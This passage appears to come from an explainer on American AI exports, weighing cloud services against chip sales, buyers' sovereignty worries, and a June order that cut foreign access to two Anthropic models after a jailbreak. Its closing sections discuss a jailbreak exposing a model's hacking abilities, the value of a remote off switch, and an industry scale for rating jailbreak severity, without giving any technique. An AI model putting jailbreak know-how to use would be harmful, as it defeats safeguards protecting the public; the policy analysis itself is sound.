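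IFP gives the example of a one-gigawatt data centre planned for Kenya, which Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced in May 2024. Construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because demand was too low. This is a good argument for starting small, though a buyer could also do that with a few machines of its own.

On security, IFP argues that a cloud operator can check who its customers are, record basic patterns of use and revoke access, whereas a company that sells chips gives up both visibility and control "the moment hardware crosses borders". That slightly overstates the loss, since IFP also notes that Nvidia has built a way to verify location into its recent Blackwell chips. But a chip's location doesn't reveal which model it is running, and the seller can't suspend a user.

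Cloud operators may not see much of what their customers do either. Microsoft knew that Israel's defence ministry was using its servers but says it did not know what the ministry had stored there. For sales to countries that are not close allies, the power to revoke access is therefore a more dependable advantage of cloud services than the ability to see how customers use them.

IFP uses "stickiness" to mean that customers who pay for a service every month keep paying, and that Chinese competitors find it harder to displace the service. It describes the result as "long-term dependence on American infrastructure". This dependence, which makes cloud exports attractive to the seller, is a risk for the buyer.

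Supplying applications narrows what the buyer can do. *Promoting the Stack*, from another American think tank, IAPS, argues that there is "radically less risk" of misuse if American hardware runs only American models for uses agreed in advance. But the paper finds it unclear whether a consortium could let customers use the equipment for anything else. Listing applications in a proposal does not restrict what the hardware can run. A ministry that owns a data centre built for hospital software can also run surveillance software there, unless someone else controls which software the machines accept.

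IAPS also sees a tension between the administration's goal of having other countries build on American technology and its plan to offer them a complete package, which leaves them little to build themselves.

### Sovereignty and the off switch

Many governments want more control over the AI they depend on. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the security think tank CNAS, reports that delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration in February 2026 that defined AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. CNAS warned in April that buyers feared both American access to their data and "kill switches" in American services, though it said these fears might be "overblown". Two months later, an order from the US government caused Anthropic's customers abroad to lose access to two models in one evening.

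The usual remedies protect data better than they protect continued access.

| Arrangement | Can it keep data from the American supplier? | Would it keep working after an order like the one in June? |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre in the buyer's country, run by an American company | Not by itself | No |
| Confidential computing on an American cloud | Largely | No |
| A model from a national champion on an American cloud | Not by itself | Only if the order left the cloud alone |
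| An open-weight model on the buyer's own machines | Yes | Yes, in the version already installed |

CNAS recommends confidential computing for sensitive work and wants the programme to offer American open-weight models to buyers who insist on independence. It recognises that open models weaken the developer's safeguards and commercial control, so it suggests keeping the most capable models closed and promoting open models only if they have passed strict tests for dangerous abilities.

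A country that runs everything itself faces other risks. CNAS describes Iranian strikes that took down two of three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, disrupting banks and payments. Amazon normally lets customers keep backup systems in other countries, but Emirati rules on where data may be stored limited this. CNAS argues that real sovereignty means being able to keep operating in a crisis. By that test, running a model on local machines gives a country more protection against a political order to switch it off, but less against a missile strike, than using an international cloud.

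GPPi, writing after the shutdown, expects any US administration to use access to advanced AI as "carrot and stick" as long as American companies lead. Washington could, for example, offer restricted technology only to countries that buy the rest of the package. GPPi doubts that Europe can end all its dependence, and advises it to choose which layers to build itself and where to accept relying on others.

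Companies hoping to sell abroad had similar worries. A technology industry source said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the US government could disable it. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy thought the order might be a one-off, but said companies would need plans for losing part of the package they were offering. The White House said it was balancing innovation with national security.

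It is too early to know how much business will be lost because of the shutdown. The 78 applications came from companies that want to sell, so they are weak evidence of foreign demand. Signed contracts and renewals would be better evidence.

Leaving American suppliers would not remove the risk. CNAS notes that Beijing has since announced draft export controls that may signal a retreat from open-weight models. Buyers would keep any Chinese models they had already downloaded, but they might not get later ones.

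### What the power to withdraw is worth

If someone had found a jailbreak that released all of Mythos' hacking abilities, Anthropic could have stopped new use of the model within hours, which it might never have managed if customers had their own copies. This is a strong reason to keep the most dangerous models on servers where someone can switch them off, even though this makes customers dependent.

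The dependence is harder to justify when the government uses the power on weak evidence or without clear rules. The June order punished customers abroad for a flaw they had not caused, and they had no say in how long the order lasted. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked what criteria he would use to lift it. Published criteria would let buyers estimate the risk of such an order before signing a contract.

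Anthropic has started drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The rating would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the technique. Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. The government could tie its response to this scale, asking for a filter when the score is low and a full withdrawal when it is very high. But the companies drafting the scale profit from keeping their models on sale, so government testers should do the scoring.

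Buyers can reduce their risk by preparing a replacement. In June, many customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which was still available, although Greenberg Traurig warned that some would first have to check their contracts and test the model. The next order might also cover a supplier's other products, so a foreign hospital could draft routine discharge letters with an older open-weight model on its own machines and send only complicated cases to a stronger hosted model. If the hosted model became unavailable, doctors would have to write the difficult letters themselves, but the rest would go out as usual.
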